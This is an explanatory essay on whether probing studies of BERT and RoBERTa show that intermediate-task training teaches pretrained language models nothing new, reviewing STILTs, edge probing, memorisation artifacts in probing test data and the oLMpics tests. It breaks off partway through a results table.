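# Do probing studies show that intermediate tasks teach pretrained language models nothing new about language?

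## Intermediate tasks, probes and the argument between them

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict words from their context, using large amounts of unlabelled text. Researchers adapt it to a particular task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, by training it further on labelled examples of that task. Since 2018, many of them have first trained the model on a different task, usually one with more labelled examples. This is called intermediate-task training. It often raises the model's final score and sometimes lowers it, and researchers disagree about why.

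One explanation is that the extra task teaches the model something about language or reasoning, which it then carries over to the target task. In probing studies, researchers look for linguistic information in models that have not had this extra training, and they commonly find it. Some use this finding to argue against the explanation, because if the model already had the skill, the extra task cannot have supplied it.

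The main experiments in the dispute date mostly from 2018 to 2021. They use models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, and RoBERTa, a 2019 model with the same architecture, trained on about ten times as much text. Both are small by 2026 standards, and their scores do not show what current systems can do.

### One sentence through the pipeline

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) uses the sentence "Mary pushed John" to explain one of its tests. BERT receives this sentence as a sequence of tokens, roughly one per word, with a special classification marker in front. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer recomputes that vector using the vectors of all the other tokens. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers and ends with 1,024 numbers per token. Because the surrounding words affect the calculation, "John" gets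 a different vector here than it would in "John pushed Mary". Most of the dispute is about what these internal vectors contain.

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe how they pretrained the model on two objectives. The first, masked language modelling, picks 15 per cent of the tokens at random and hides most of them behind a placeholder. The network has to predict the original tokens from the words on both sides. If "pushed" were hidden in "Mary pushed John", the network would assign probabilities to the words that might fill the gap. The answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and BERT could learn from some 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The second objective was to judge, from the vector of the classification marker, whether two sentences had been next to each other in the source. RoBERTa was pretrained with masked language modelling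 alone.

For fine-tuning, the researchers then add one new output layer on top of the pretrained network. Let C be the final vector of the classification marker. For a task with K possible labels, the new layer is a table of weights W with K rows and one column for each number in C. The model's probabilities for the labels are softmax(CWᵀ), where softmax converts K scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training on the labelled examples then changes all the weights, old and new. For a task with three labels, the new layer of the large BERT has 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 weights, against about 340 million pretrained ones, so the model starts a new task with almost all its weights already trained.

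In intermediate-task training this happens twice. A common first task is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus, which has about 393,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the pair "Mary pushed John" and "Someone pushed John" would be labelled as entailment. The researchers then replace the output layer with a new one and fine-tune the network again on the target task. That might be RTE (Recognizing Textual Entailment), which has only about 2,500 training pairs and two labels. A target example might pair "Mary pushed John" with "John pushed Mary". The first does not entail the second, but a model that relied only on shared words would predict that it does. Because the researchers discard the MNLI output layer, anything MNLI contributes to RTE must be in the weights of the network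 beneath it.

Probing keeps those weights frozen. Researchers run sentences through the pretrained model and train a small separate classifier, the probe, on the vectors that come out. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes f for the model and f_l(x) for the vectors it produces at layer l from an input x. The probe g maps f_l(x) to some property z. In the example, z could be the semantic role of "John", either the one who pushes or the one who gets pushed. The probe that Tenney and colleagues built gets only the vectors for "pushed" and "John", not the one for "Mary". If it can label roles correctly across many sentences, and clearly better than a classifier that gets the words without context, then those two vectors must contain some information about the rest of the sentence. In that case the role is encoded, meaning that a probe can recover it. This doesn't show whether the model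 uses the role when it makes its own predictions.

### Where intermediate-task training came from

Researchers were already transferring models from one labelled task to another before 2018. In computer vision, they routinely fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and others had trained sentence encoders on inference or translation data. A footnote in the BERT paper also mentioned unpublished gains on RTE from joint training with MNLI. In *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018) turned the idea into a general method and named it Supplementary Training on Intermediate Labeled-data Tasks.

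They worried that fine-tuning was brittle. Weights that suit word prediction may not be a good starting point for learning classification. With few target examples, fine-tuning has to move the weights far enough to solve the task, but not so far that the model overfits or loses what it learned in pretraining. Training on a large labelled task between pretraining and fine-tuning might make this easier.

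They tried the recipe on the 24-layer BERT, on GPT, and on a variant of ELMo. GPT is an OpenAI model that predicts each word from the words to its left, and ELMo is an older design from the Allen Institute for AI. They used four intermediate tasks. Two were inference corpora, MNLI and the similar SNLI, which draws on image captions. In QQP, the model had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They built the last task themselves from 600,000 sentences in a corpus of books. They damaged half of the sentences by swapping two to four pairs of words, and the model had to identify which ones were damaged. BERT and GPT had already been pretrained on this corpus, so the task was new to them but added no new text. The targets were the nine tasks of GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding.

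| Model | GLUE average without an intermediate task | GLUE average with one | RTE without | RTE with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.4 | 81.8 | 70.1 | 80.1 |
| GPT | 74.1 | 76.9 | 56.0 | 69.1 |
| ELMo | 62.2 | 65.9 | 52.3 | 54.4 |

These are test scores, but for each target task Phang and colleagues used whichever option had done best on the development data, including the option of no intermediate task. The right-hand figures therefore show what a careful user could get, which is more than any single intermediate task delivered. BERT's average over nine tasks rose by 1.4 points, but about 1.1 of those came from a ten-point gain on RTE. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if sentences are grammatical, BERT rose from 60.5 to 62.1 even though the option selected was plain fine-tuning. That rise presumably came from the large number of restarts, up to 100 on the small tasks.

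On the development data, where the comparison is more direct, training on MNLI first raised BERT's RTE score from 70.0 to 83.4, and training on QQP first raised it to 74.7. The real-or-damaged task lowered it to 59.6. All four intermediate tasks lowered BERT's score on CoLA. Sentence-pair target tasks tended to gain more than single-sentence ones, and target tasks with little data gained most. With only 1,000 RTE examples, BERT scored 69.0 without MNLI and 82.7 with it.

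The second benefit that Phang and colleagues reported was stability. Fine-tuning the large BERT on a small dataset sometimes produces a degenerate run, in which the model performs at chance level. A good run and a degenerate one may differ only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. Phang and colleagues ran each of the smaller tasks twenty times, with and without MNLI as an intermediate task. With at most 5,000 target examples, adding MNLI reduced the number of degenerate runs from five to one on SST, which tests the sentiment of film reviews, and from two to none on STS, which tests similarity of meaning. Scores also varied less between runs, even on targets where the best score did not improve.

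So the two benefits can occur separately, and RTE shows a gain that fewer degenerate runs cannot explain by themselves. Its scores of 70.0 without intermediate training and 83.4 after MNLI are each the best of twenty runs, and the best of twenty is hardly ever a degenerate run. The exact size of the gap is less certain. In a separate round of experiments that capped the training data at 5,000 examples, which leaves RTE's training set unchanged, the best run without intermediate training reached 74.0 instead of 70.0, while the best run after MNLI again reached 83.4.

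Phang and colleagues said little about what the model learns from the intermediate task. Their one concrete suggestion concerned the vector each model uses for classification, not linguistic knowledge. They noticed that the real-or-damaged task helped GPT and hurt BERT, and suggested that this was because BERT's pretraining had already used its marker's vector for a classification objective. GPT classifies from the last token's vector, which had not been used that way until the intermediate task trained it.

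### The objection from probing

Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) looked for the explanation in linguistic skills. In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, they asked which skills a model acquires from the intermediate task and which of those help it on the target. They treated these as separate questions because a model might acquire a skill that doesn't help on the target. After surveying 110 pairs of tasks, they concluded that intermediate tasks requiring complex reasoning and inference tend to work best.

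Chang and Lu (2021), in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*, doubted that skills were the right place to look. They suspected that the linguistic knowledge an intermediate task provides "could be less contributive than previous belief", because probing had already found diverse linguistic skills in the vectors of pretrained models. They cited four papers for this:

- Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, tested ELMo's frozen vectors for parts of speech and word senses.
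- Tenney, Xia and colleagues tested four models, BERT among them, for syntactic and semantic relations.
- Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked at which of BERT's layers each kind of information appears.
- Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *oLMpics*, tested BERT and RoBERTa on eight reasoning tasks.

For Chang and Lu the remark was a reason to run an experiment, in which they tried out intermediate tasks with the supposed skill removed. They did not develop it as an argument, and they added that common sense and complex reasoning may still be good properties for an intermediate task to have. Spelled out in full, the reasoning behind the remark would be this:

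1. Probes recover a wide range of linguistic skills from the frozen vectors of pretrained models.
2. If a probe can recover a skill from those vectors, the model has already learned that skill.
3. The skills that a helpful intermediate task might supply are among the ones that probes recover.
4. Training cannot supply a skill that the model already has.
5. Therefore the gain from intermediate tasks comes from something other than new linguistic skill.

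The first premise is a report of experimental results, and the question is how widely they apply. The second is an interpretation of what a probe does. Belinkov observes that people take a good probe score to show different things, such as the quality of the vectors or how easily information can be extracted from them, and often leave these terms undefined.

The citations support the third premise least. Chang and Lu worked with RoBERTa, and only one of the four papers, by Talmor and colleagues, examines that model. Its main result is mixed, since every model tested failed on half of the reasoning tasks. Tenney and colleagues likewise found much larger gains from context on syntax than on semantics. The intermediate tasks that Pruksachatkun and colleagues favoured test commonsense reasoning, so evidence that a model encodes parts of speech is weak support for this premise.

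Whether the fourth premise is as obviously true as it sounds depends on what it means for a model to have a skill, and therefore on what would count as giving it a new one.

### What "new linguistic knowledge" could mean

The most demanding reading is that the model gains new information, meaning that after the intermediate task a probe can recover something from the vectors that no probe could recover before. In the example, no probe could recover who pushed whom from the pretrained vectors of "pushed" and "John", but a probe could do so after the model was trained on MNLI.

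*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a model's vectors cannot contain more information about a sentence's linguistic properties than the sentence itself does. Let s be the sentence, h the vectors that the model computes from it, and z a linguistic property. The mutual information I(z; h) measures how much knowing either z or h reduces uncertainty about the other. Since h is a function of s, the data-processing inequality gives I(z; h) ≤ I(z; s). If different sentences always yield different vectors, s can in principle be recovered from h, and the two quantities are equal. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about who pushed whom as the words "Mary pushed John" do. This is true both before and after the intermediate task, so the task adds no information in this sense. It would also be true of a network with random weights that gave different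 sentences different vectors. A useful notion of new information therefore has to mean information that a probe of reasonable size, with a reasonable amount of data, could not recover before the intermediate task.

That qualification leads to a weaker reading, that the intermediate task makes information easier to extract. Suppose a probe needed 10,000 labelled sentences to learn to read the role of "John" from the pretrained vectors, and only 500 after the intermediate task. The role was encoded all along, but the change matters in practice because the output layer for RTE is itself a small classifier, with one vector as input and about 2,500 examples to learn from. If decoding the role from the vector of "John" takes a larger classifier, the output layer cannot use it until further training makes it easier to decode. Tenney and colleagues allowed for this possibility when they noted that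 some information might not be easily accessible without fine-tuning.

The model might also learn a new way to use information it already encodes. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, and that a successful probe doesn't show whether the model relies on the property. For example, BERT's vectors might encode that Mary did the pushing in "Mary pushed John". If BERT were fine-tuned directly on RTE, it might still learn to answer by counting shared words, because that works on most of the 2,500 examples, and so conclude that "John pushed Mary" follows. MNLI's hundreds of thousands of pairs might include enough cases where counting words gives the wrong answer to teach the model to rely on who did what to whom. A probe for these roles could score the same before and after training on MNLI, even though the model's answers changed.

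A fourth possibility is that the intermediate task adds no linguistic knowledge and only makes the next round of training easier, by moving the weights to a place from which optimisation goes well. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) traces unstable fine-tuning to two problems. In some runs the gradients, which determine how far each weight should move, shrink almost to nothing early on, and the model stops learning. Other runs fit the training data equally well but differ in how well they do on new examples. The paper's remedy was a better fine-tuning procedure, with no second task. If an intermediate task has the same effect, it raises the target score without teaching the model anything about English.

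Chang and Lu lean towards an explanation of this sort. They suggest that the intermediate task offers "high-level guidance" across the gap between pretraining and fine-tuning. In their example, RoBERTa might learn to gather the meaning of a sentence into the vector of the classification marker, which masked language modelling never required. Moving the meaning to the vector that the output layer uses makes optimisation easier, but it also makes the meaning easier to extract, so the two explanations can be hard to separate.

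To show that intermediate tasks teach nothing new about language, the objection has to rule out new information, easier extraction and new use. A probe on a pretrained model directly tests only for new information, and only for the properties that researchers have thought to test. Someone could decline to call easier extraction or new use "knowledge", but the claim would then be much smaller than it sounds, since either could be what lets a model recognise that John did not push Mary. The objection relies on easier optimisation as the rival explanation, because a gain that does not come from linguistic knowledge must come from somewhere else. Chang and Lu's own claim, that the knowledge contributes less than people had believed, is weaker than the full conclusion. It would be true if easier optimisation accounted for a substantial share of the gain, even if new linguistic skill accounted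 for the rest.

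## What probes find in pretrained models before any fine-tuning

Of the four probing papers that Chang and Lu cited, *What do you learn from context?* tests the widest range of linguistic properties, and researchers were still using its tests in 2025. In their method, edge probing, Tenney and colleagues split existing linguistic analyses of sentences into separate links, or edges, between parts of a sentence, and trained a probe to label each link on its own.

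### How edge probing works

In "Mary pushed John", the link between "pushed" and "Mary" is labelled ARG0, for the agent (the one who pushes), and the link between "pushed" and "John" is labelled ARG1, for the patient. Tenney and colleagues gave the probe the positions of the words, so it had to predict only the label. A complete system for semantic role labelling also has to find the verbs and their arguments, so its scores are not comparable with the probe's.

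The probe handles a link in four steps:

1. The frozen model computes vectors for the whole sentence. The 24-layer BERT produces 25 vectors for each token: one for the word by itself, before any context comes in, and one from each layer. The probe combines them into a weighted average, with weights that it learns separately for each task.
2. The probe shortens this average from 1,024 numbers to 256. It uses one learned table of weights for the first part of the link and another for the second.
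3. The probe pools each part into a single vector. "John" is one token, but an argument such as "strawberry ice cream" has several. The probe computes a score for each token in the phrase, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds up the weighted vectors. No vector from outside the phrase enters the sum.
4. The probe joins the two pooled vectors and passes them through a small two-layer neural network, which outputs a separate probability for every possible label. For semantic roles there are 66 labels.

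For semantic roles the probe learns from about 600,000 labelled links, and for the smallest task from about 1,800.

The probe makes 66 yes-or-no decisions per link, and usually only one of them should be "yes", so a probe that always answered "no" would be right more than 98 per cent of the time. Tenney and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which ignores correct "no" answers. Suppose the probe correctly labels Mary as ARG0 and John as ARG1, but also labels Mary as ARG1. Two of its three "yes" answers are right, so its precision is 0.67. It has found both of the correct labels, so its recall is 1. F1 is 2 × 0.67 × 1 / (0.67 + 1) = 0.8, or 80 on the paper's scale.

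The baseline is the same probe trained only on BERT's context-free word vectors. "Pushed" and "John" have the same vectors in "Mary pushed John" as in "John pushed Mary", so the baseline has to give the same answer for that pair in both sentences. It can still score well by learning what is typical, for instance that ice cream is hardly ever the agent of "eat".

### What the probes recovered from BERT

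The suite has eight kinds of task. Two of them, coreference and proto-roles, come with two datasets each. These are the F1 scores for the 24-layer BERT:

| Task | What the probe has to label | Words only | With context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" as a noun | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Constituents | "is a global brand" as a verb phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Dependencies | "atmosphere" as the subject of "fun" in "Atmosphere is always fun" | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
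| Entities | "Disney" as an organisation | 91.8 | 96.5 | 4.7 |
| Semantic roles | "John" as the one who gets pushed | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | whether "it" refers to Disney | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | properties such as whether Mary is aware of pushing | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | the same kind of property, on other texts | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 |
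| Coreference (Winograd) | whether "they" means the characters or the audiences in "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy" | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 |
| Relations | a burst and the pressure behind it as effect and cause | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 |

The gain from context on part of speech looks modest because the words alone are enough to get most cases right. Context closes about three-quarters of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for both part of speech and dependencies. It closes two-thirds of the gap for semantic roles and only about a seventh for SPR2.

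The Winograd figure is the least certain. Its 95 per cent interval extends about 6 points either way, and single runs of the probe scored from the mid-fifties to the high sixties. ELMo showed no gain on this task, and the 12-layer BERT gained less than a point.

Tenney and colleagues concluded that the vectors encode "syntax more so than higher-level semantics". The same pattern appeared within semantic roles. The 24-layer BERT improved on its baseline by 18.3 points on core roles, such as who pushes and who gets pushed, which follow sentence structure closely. It improved by 10.0 points on roles such as purpose, cause and negation, which depend more on meaning.

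The conclusion fits ELMo better than BERT, which Google released after Tenney and colleagues had first submitted their paper. ELMo gained 8.7 points on ordinary coreference, but the large BERT gained as much on coreference as on dependencies. Relations, which are supposed to require semantic reasoning, show the largest gain of all. Tenney and colleagues suspected a shortcut, since a word like "caused" can reveal the relation. When they gave the baseline the sentence's words without their order, it recovered more than 70 per cent of ELMo's advantage. BERT's clearly weak results are therefore on proto-roles and Winograd pronouns, which depend on what people know, want or intend.

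A probe recovers core semantic roles from pretrained BERT with an F1 of 94.6. This is a strong argument against the idea that an intermediate task teaches the model who did what to whom, but a much weaker one against the idea that some tasks might teach it common sense.

The scores also depend on the probe having access to every layer. Tenney and colleagues also tested a probe that received only the context-free vectors and the top layer. For the large BERT, the average score fell from 87.3 to 84.2, and the score on constituents fell from 87.0 to 80.1. They attributed the drop to the most relevant information being in the intermediate layers. In ordinary fine-tuning, the output layer receives only the top layer, so further training may still have to bring that information up to the top layer.

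### How much of this comes from pretraining

Even an untrained network mixes information from neighbouring words into each vector, and a probe may learn to use that information to beat the word-only baseline. To measure this effect, Tenney and colleagues built a copy of ELMo in which every weight above the word level was random, so it had learned nothing about how English words combine. Probes still scored higher on its vectors than on the words alone. The learned weights accounted for a little over 70 per cent of ELMo's total gain, and the architecture supplied the rest.

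A second control tested how much of the gain depends on words beyond the nearest ones. Adding a layer that let the word-only baseline see one neighbour on each side closed 72 per cent of the gap to the full ELMo, averaged over the tasks. Two neighbours on each side closed 79 per cent. With this five-word window, the baseline matched ELMo on constituents and reached 80 to 90 per cent of its performance on parts of speech, dependencies and core roles, but it fell further behind on coreference and proto-roles.

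The window layer's success shows that a small network with a few words of context can learn most of what these tests require. For example, "the" in front of a word is good evidence that a noun is coming. Most of the test items require much less grasp of sentence structure than the task names suggest. The result does not show that ELMo lacks syntactic knowledge, because the window layer learns from the labels.

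In the dependency task, the two linked words may be adjacent or far apart. The window models and the random ELMo did well on adjacent words, but their scores fell rapidly with distance. The full ELMo lost only 7 points between adjacent words and words eight tokens apart, so pretraining had taught it something about long-distance structure that neither control captured.

Tenney and colleagues ran both controls on ELMo only. Later work compared pretrained and random versions of BERT and RoBERTa and found a problem in the test data.

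### Memorisation in the test data

In several studies, probes scored almost as well on random networks as on pretrained ones. Some researchers concluded that edge probing measures what the probe can learn from its training labels and gives little evidence of what the model encodes. They proposed other ways to design or score probes, including control tasks and description lengths. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, kept the ordinary probes and instead examined the data, using 17 datasets for 10 tasks, including all those in the table above.

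Ray Choudhury and Kalra found that many test items repeat items from the training set. If "Google" occurs in the training data only with the label "organisation" and appears again in the test, a probe can answer correctly by remembering the pair, without any information about the sentence. They calculated that this kind of memorisation would succeed for 98 per cent of test items in the OntoNotes part-of-speech data, 71 per cent for entities, 45 per cent for constituents, 37 per cent for ordinary coreference, 32 per cent for semantic roles, 7 per cent for SPR2 and 3 per cent for relations.

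They then removed those items from the test sets and compared pretrained models with randomly initialised copies. The table gives the results for the 12-layer RoBERTa, using a probe with one hidden layer. The figures are accuracy percentages, except for the proto-roles, which are F1 scores. For coreference they used a set rebalanced between "yes" and "no" answers.

| Task | Pretrained RoBERTa | Random copy |
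|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (OntoNotes) | 84.2 | 40.8 |
| Entities (OntoNotes) | 87.4 | 41.8 |
| Constituents | 71.1 | 49.4 |
| Dependency labels (English Web Treebank) | 81.6 | 42.4 |
| Semantic roles | 80.9 | 51.3 |
| Coreference (OntoNotes) | 87.4 | 73.1 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 83.7 | 63.5 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 77.3 | 71.5 |
| Coreference (Winograd) | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Relations | 63.8 | 26.0 |

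Most of the gaps between the pretrained and random models are wide. On the unfiltered part-of-speech data, the probe scored about 97 with the pretrained model and about 78 with the random copy, so filtering more than doubled the difference. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random networks lost more from the filtering than the pretrained ones did, which suggests that probes on random vectors relied more on memorization. Ray Choudhury and Kalra concluded that pretrained models encode more grammar than random ones, and that the test data had hidden much of the difference.

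This supports the objection by strengthening the case that pretraining teaches syntax, and it supplies the evidence on RoBERTa that most of Chang and Lu's citations lacked. A second 2023 study, *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* by Starace, Papakostas and colleagues, also supports the objection. Its small probes, trained on the frozen 12-layer RoBERTa, labelled parts of speech with 95.6 per cent accuracy and dependencies with 90.9 per cent.

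But filtering also lowered the pretrained scores. RoBERTa's score fell from about 97 to 84 on parts of speech and from about 80 to 71 on constituents. Its score on semantic roles fell less, from about 85 to 81. The high figures in the literature are averages over many easy items and fewer hard ones, and an intermediate task could plausibly still help with the hard ones.

The Winograd row counts most against the objection. The dataset has equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so guessing scores about 50, and pretrained RoBERTa scored 51.6. BERT scored 59.9 with the same probe and 48.4 with a simpler linear one. Ray Choudhury and Kalra probed only the top layer of small models, and lower layers may have contained the information. Still, this result is not evidence that pretrained RoBERTa could already resolve such pronouns.

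### Where in the network the information lies

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney and colleagues used the same tasks to study which layers of BERT encode which information. The classical pipeline is the order in which older language software analyzed a sentence, starting with parts of speech, then grammatical structure, entities, semantic roles and finally coreference.

Their first measure, the centre of gravity, uses the weights from step 1 of the probe. The probe learns a weight s(ℓ) for each layer ℓ, where layer 0 is the word by itself and the weights add up to one. The centre of gravity is the sum of ℓ · s(ℓ) over all layers. For example, a probe that put half its weight on layer 4 and half on layer 8 would have a centre of gravity of 6.

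For the second measure, they trained a series of probes. The first used only layer 0, the next used layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the whole network. Δ(ℓ) is the rise in score when layer ℓ is added. The expected layer is the sum of ℓ · Δ(ℓ) divided by the sum of Δ(ℓ), counting from layer 1. If a three-layer model scored 76 on the words alone (layer 0) and then 84, 90 and 92 as each layer was added, the rises would be 8, 6 and 2, and the expected layer would be (1 × 8 + 2 × 6 + 3 × 2) / 16, or about 1.6.

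On both measures, the large BERT followed the classical order, with parts of speech earliest, then constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The measures gave different depths, however. Most of the gains in score came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to shallow statistics, which are enough to guess many cases. In the 12-layer BERT, 89 per cent of parts of speech were already correct at layer 0.

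The order also holds only on average. In one of their examples, a sports report says a player "smoked toronto" in the playoffs. Probes on the lower layers of the 12-layer BERT labelled Toronto as a place. In higher layers, the role probe identified Toronto as the one getting smoked, and the entity label then changed to organisation, meaning the team. Here the entity label, which normally comes first, depended on the semantic role.

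Syntactic information was concentrated in a few of BERT's layers, but for relations and proto-roles the layer weights were close to uniform and the probing score rose gradually through nearly the whole network. Tenney and colleagues could not tell whether BERT has difficulty representing the right abstractions for these tasks or semantic information is just harder to localise. If BERT does have that difficulty, an intermediate task could still teach it something.

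Peters and colleagues had found a coarser version of this order in a second 2018 paper, *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, where phrase structure appeared at lower layers than coreference. They had also observed that a network can discard information in its higher layers, and that the top layers may specialise in predicting the next word. Both observations fit probes' lower scores on BERT's top layer.

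Later studies support this layer order less clearly. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) reports roughly the same sequence in a Dutch model and in the multilingual BERT, but finds part-of-speech information spread over more layers than its peak suggests. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the evidence and found that a separation by layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". Using a probe that also takes account of token positions, random seeds and the stage of training, they found stronger regularities than those of layer depth. They still regarded BERT's structure as linguistically grounded, and the objection depends only on whether the information is present, whatever its order.

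### Newer and larger models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, released in 2024. By their figures, Llama was trained on over a thousand times as much text as BERT. In six languages, they tested for a word's lemma (its dictionary form, which "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (which "walked" and "jumped" share).

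A linear probe recovered inflection with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy at every layer of almost every model, though accuracy for Turkish was 85 to 92 per cent. Its accuracy on the lemma was mostly 80 to 100 per cent in the lower layers and fell in the upper layers, in one model from 90 per cent to 30. A probe with a hidden layer lost less accuracy, so the upper layers still encoded the lemma, but in a form that was harder to extract. The same patterns held in models with and without instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good responses.

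The basic finding therefore holds for grammatical form in models far larger than BERT, but Li and Subramani did not test semantic roles or coreference. For the full sequence, *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes syntax before semantics as the emerging consensus, though its own geometric analysis only partly confirms that order.

Probing studies also still cover skills unevenly. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) systematically reviews 147 probing studies on syntax alone. Much less of the evidence concerns common sense, and some of it is negative. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) summarises research showing that models typically react to grammatical errors in earlier layers than to errors of meaning. In the same research, sentences that only violate common sense often produce no significant reaction at any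 intermediate layer.

The broadest comparison is *Holmes* (2024), a benchmark that draws on more than 270 probing studies and over 200 datasets. It tested more than 50 language models on morphology, syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. Larger models tended to score higher, and the models did best on morphology and syntax, in line with what Tenney and colleagues found in 2019.

*Holmes* also reports that instruction tuning unexpectedly and significantly affected the scores, particularly for morphology and syntax. Li and Subramani saw no such difference, but they measured only two properties of single words. If the *Holmes* result is right, supervised training after pretraining can change what a probe recovers even for the skills that pretraining covers best. But the change could be a loss or a gain, and instruction tuning usually combines many tasks, so the result does not show what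 a single intermediate task such as MNLI would do.

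## Tests without fine-tuning and learning curves: the oLMpics study

An edge probe can learn from as many as 600,000 labelled links, so some of its accuracy may come from the labels and not from the pretrained model. Talmor and colleagues designed their 2019 study (published in a journal in 2020) to separate these two sources. Its eight tasks, which involve comparing quantities, handling negation or combining facts, also test skills closer to the ones that Pruksachatkun and colleagues credited to good intermediate tasks. The study tested five pretrained models: BERT and RoBERTa, each with 12 and with 24 layers, and BERT-WWM, a 24-layer BERT whose pretraining hid whole words instead of fragments.

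### Filling a gap without any training

Six of the tasks have the model predict a hidden word, the one task it was trained on in pretraining. The model receives a sentence such as "A chicken ___ has horns" and computes a vector for the gap. The pretrained model's head, a small network, turns that vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Talmor and colleagues kept the scores of a few candidate words, here "never", "rarely", "sometimes", "often" and "always", and set all the others to minus infinity. Softmax then divides the probability among the candidates, and the most probable one is the model's answer.

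This is a zero-shot test, so the model's weights don't change and a good score has to come from pretraining. A good score here also shows more than a good probe score does, because the model itself uses the information to make a prediction.

A model might still fail because the sentence is worded unlike anything in its pretraining data. To allow for this, Talmor and colleagues also trained the head on 62, 125, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples, keeping the vectors fixed, and averaged the accuracy over several runs. If the vectors already contain the information the task needs, a few examples should be enough for the head to adjust to the wording.

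The oLMpics study summarises each learning curve with two numbers. MAX is the highest accuracy on the curve. WS is a weighted average, with weights that fall from 0.23 for the smallest training set to 0.07 for the largest. A model that scored 50, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 would have a MAX of 100 but a WS of only 64.5. WS is therefore a rough measure of ease of extraction.

A good curve can still mislead, since the head may learn the task from the examples alone. The study has three checks on this:

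- In the no-language control, the sentence shrinks to the items that determine the answer. An age question becomes "24 ___ 55", and the possible answers become the nonsense words "blah" and "ya".
- In the perturbed-language control, nonsense replaces only the key words, such as "age" and "than". If accuracy hardly drops under either control, knowledge of English cannot explain it.
- The baseline is a head of similar shape with no pretrained network beneath it. It receives GloVe vectors, which come from a 2014 method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context.

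The other two tasks do not fit this design because their answers are often longer than one token. Instead, the model receives the question together with each possible answer, and a new network scores each pair from the vector of the classification marker. This network starts with random weights, so a zero-shot test would be meaningless. Talmor and colleagues trained it together with the whole pretrained model, so the scores on these two tasks are ordinary fine-tuning scores and cannot by themselves show what the model had learned before fine-tuning.

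### Comparing ages

In the age task, the model reads "A 21 year old person is ___ than me in age", followed by the speaker's own age, and chooses between "younger" and "older". The training examples used ages from 43 to 120 and the test examples used ages from 15 to 38, so remembering particular numbers didn't help. The last column gives the weighted average drop in accuracy under the no-language control.

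| Model | Zero-shot | WS | MAX | Drop without language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 24 layers | 98 | 98 | 100 | 51 |
| BERT-WWM | 70 | 82 | 100 | 15 |
| RoBERTa, 12 layers | 68 | 75 | 91 | 25 |
| BERT, 24 layers | 50 | 52 | 57 | 0 |
| BERT, 12 layers | 49 | 49 | 50 | 0 |
| Baseline | 49 | 58 | 79 | 0 |

The large RoBERTa could compare two ordinary ages without any training on the task, so no intermediate task could have taught it to do so. The objection from probing therefore works well for this model, but not for the large BERT, which started at chance and hardly improved. BERT-WWM also reached 100% accuracy, but it kept most of that accuracy when the language was removed from the input, so it probably learned part of the task from the examples.

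The baseline's score of 79 shows that a high final score can be weak evidence about pretraining. The baseline beat the large BERT, though the comparison is uneven because the baseline's head receives the vectors of the ages, while BERT's head receives only the vector of the gap.

Talmor and colleagues then changed the sentence to test how far RoBERTa's skill extended. When they gave birth years instead of ages, the correct answer was reversed, since someone born in 1980 is older than someone born in 2000. RoBERTa scored 76 per cent, again with no training. When they put typical ages into the birth-year sentence, so that one person was born in, say, 24 and the other in 55, its accuracy fell to 12 per cent. Guessing would score 50, so the model usually gave the opposite of the right answer. It seems to have treated the numbers as ages and ignored the words "born in". When they put birth years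 into the age sentence, RoBERTa always answered "older".

So RoBERTa had learned something narrower in pretraining than how to compare numbers as the sentence requires. An intermediate task might still broaden that ability, but neither the 98 per cent score nor a probe trained on typical ages would show that anything was left to learn.

### The other seven tasks

This table compares the 24-layer RoBERTa with the baseline. The first column of scores is zero-shot and the other two are MAX.

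| Task | What the model has to choose | Chance | RoBERTa, zero-shot | RoBERTa, trained | Baseline, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size | whether an airplane is larger or smaller than a house | 50 | 84 | 91 | 74 |
| Antonym negation | "not" or "really" in "It was ___ hot, it was really cold" | 50 | 75 | 91 | 80 |
| Taxonomy conjunction | whether a ferry and a floatplane are both vehicles, airplanes or boats | 33 | 45 | 56 | 47 |
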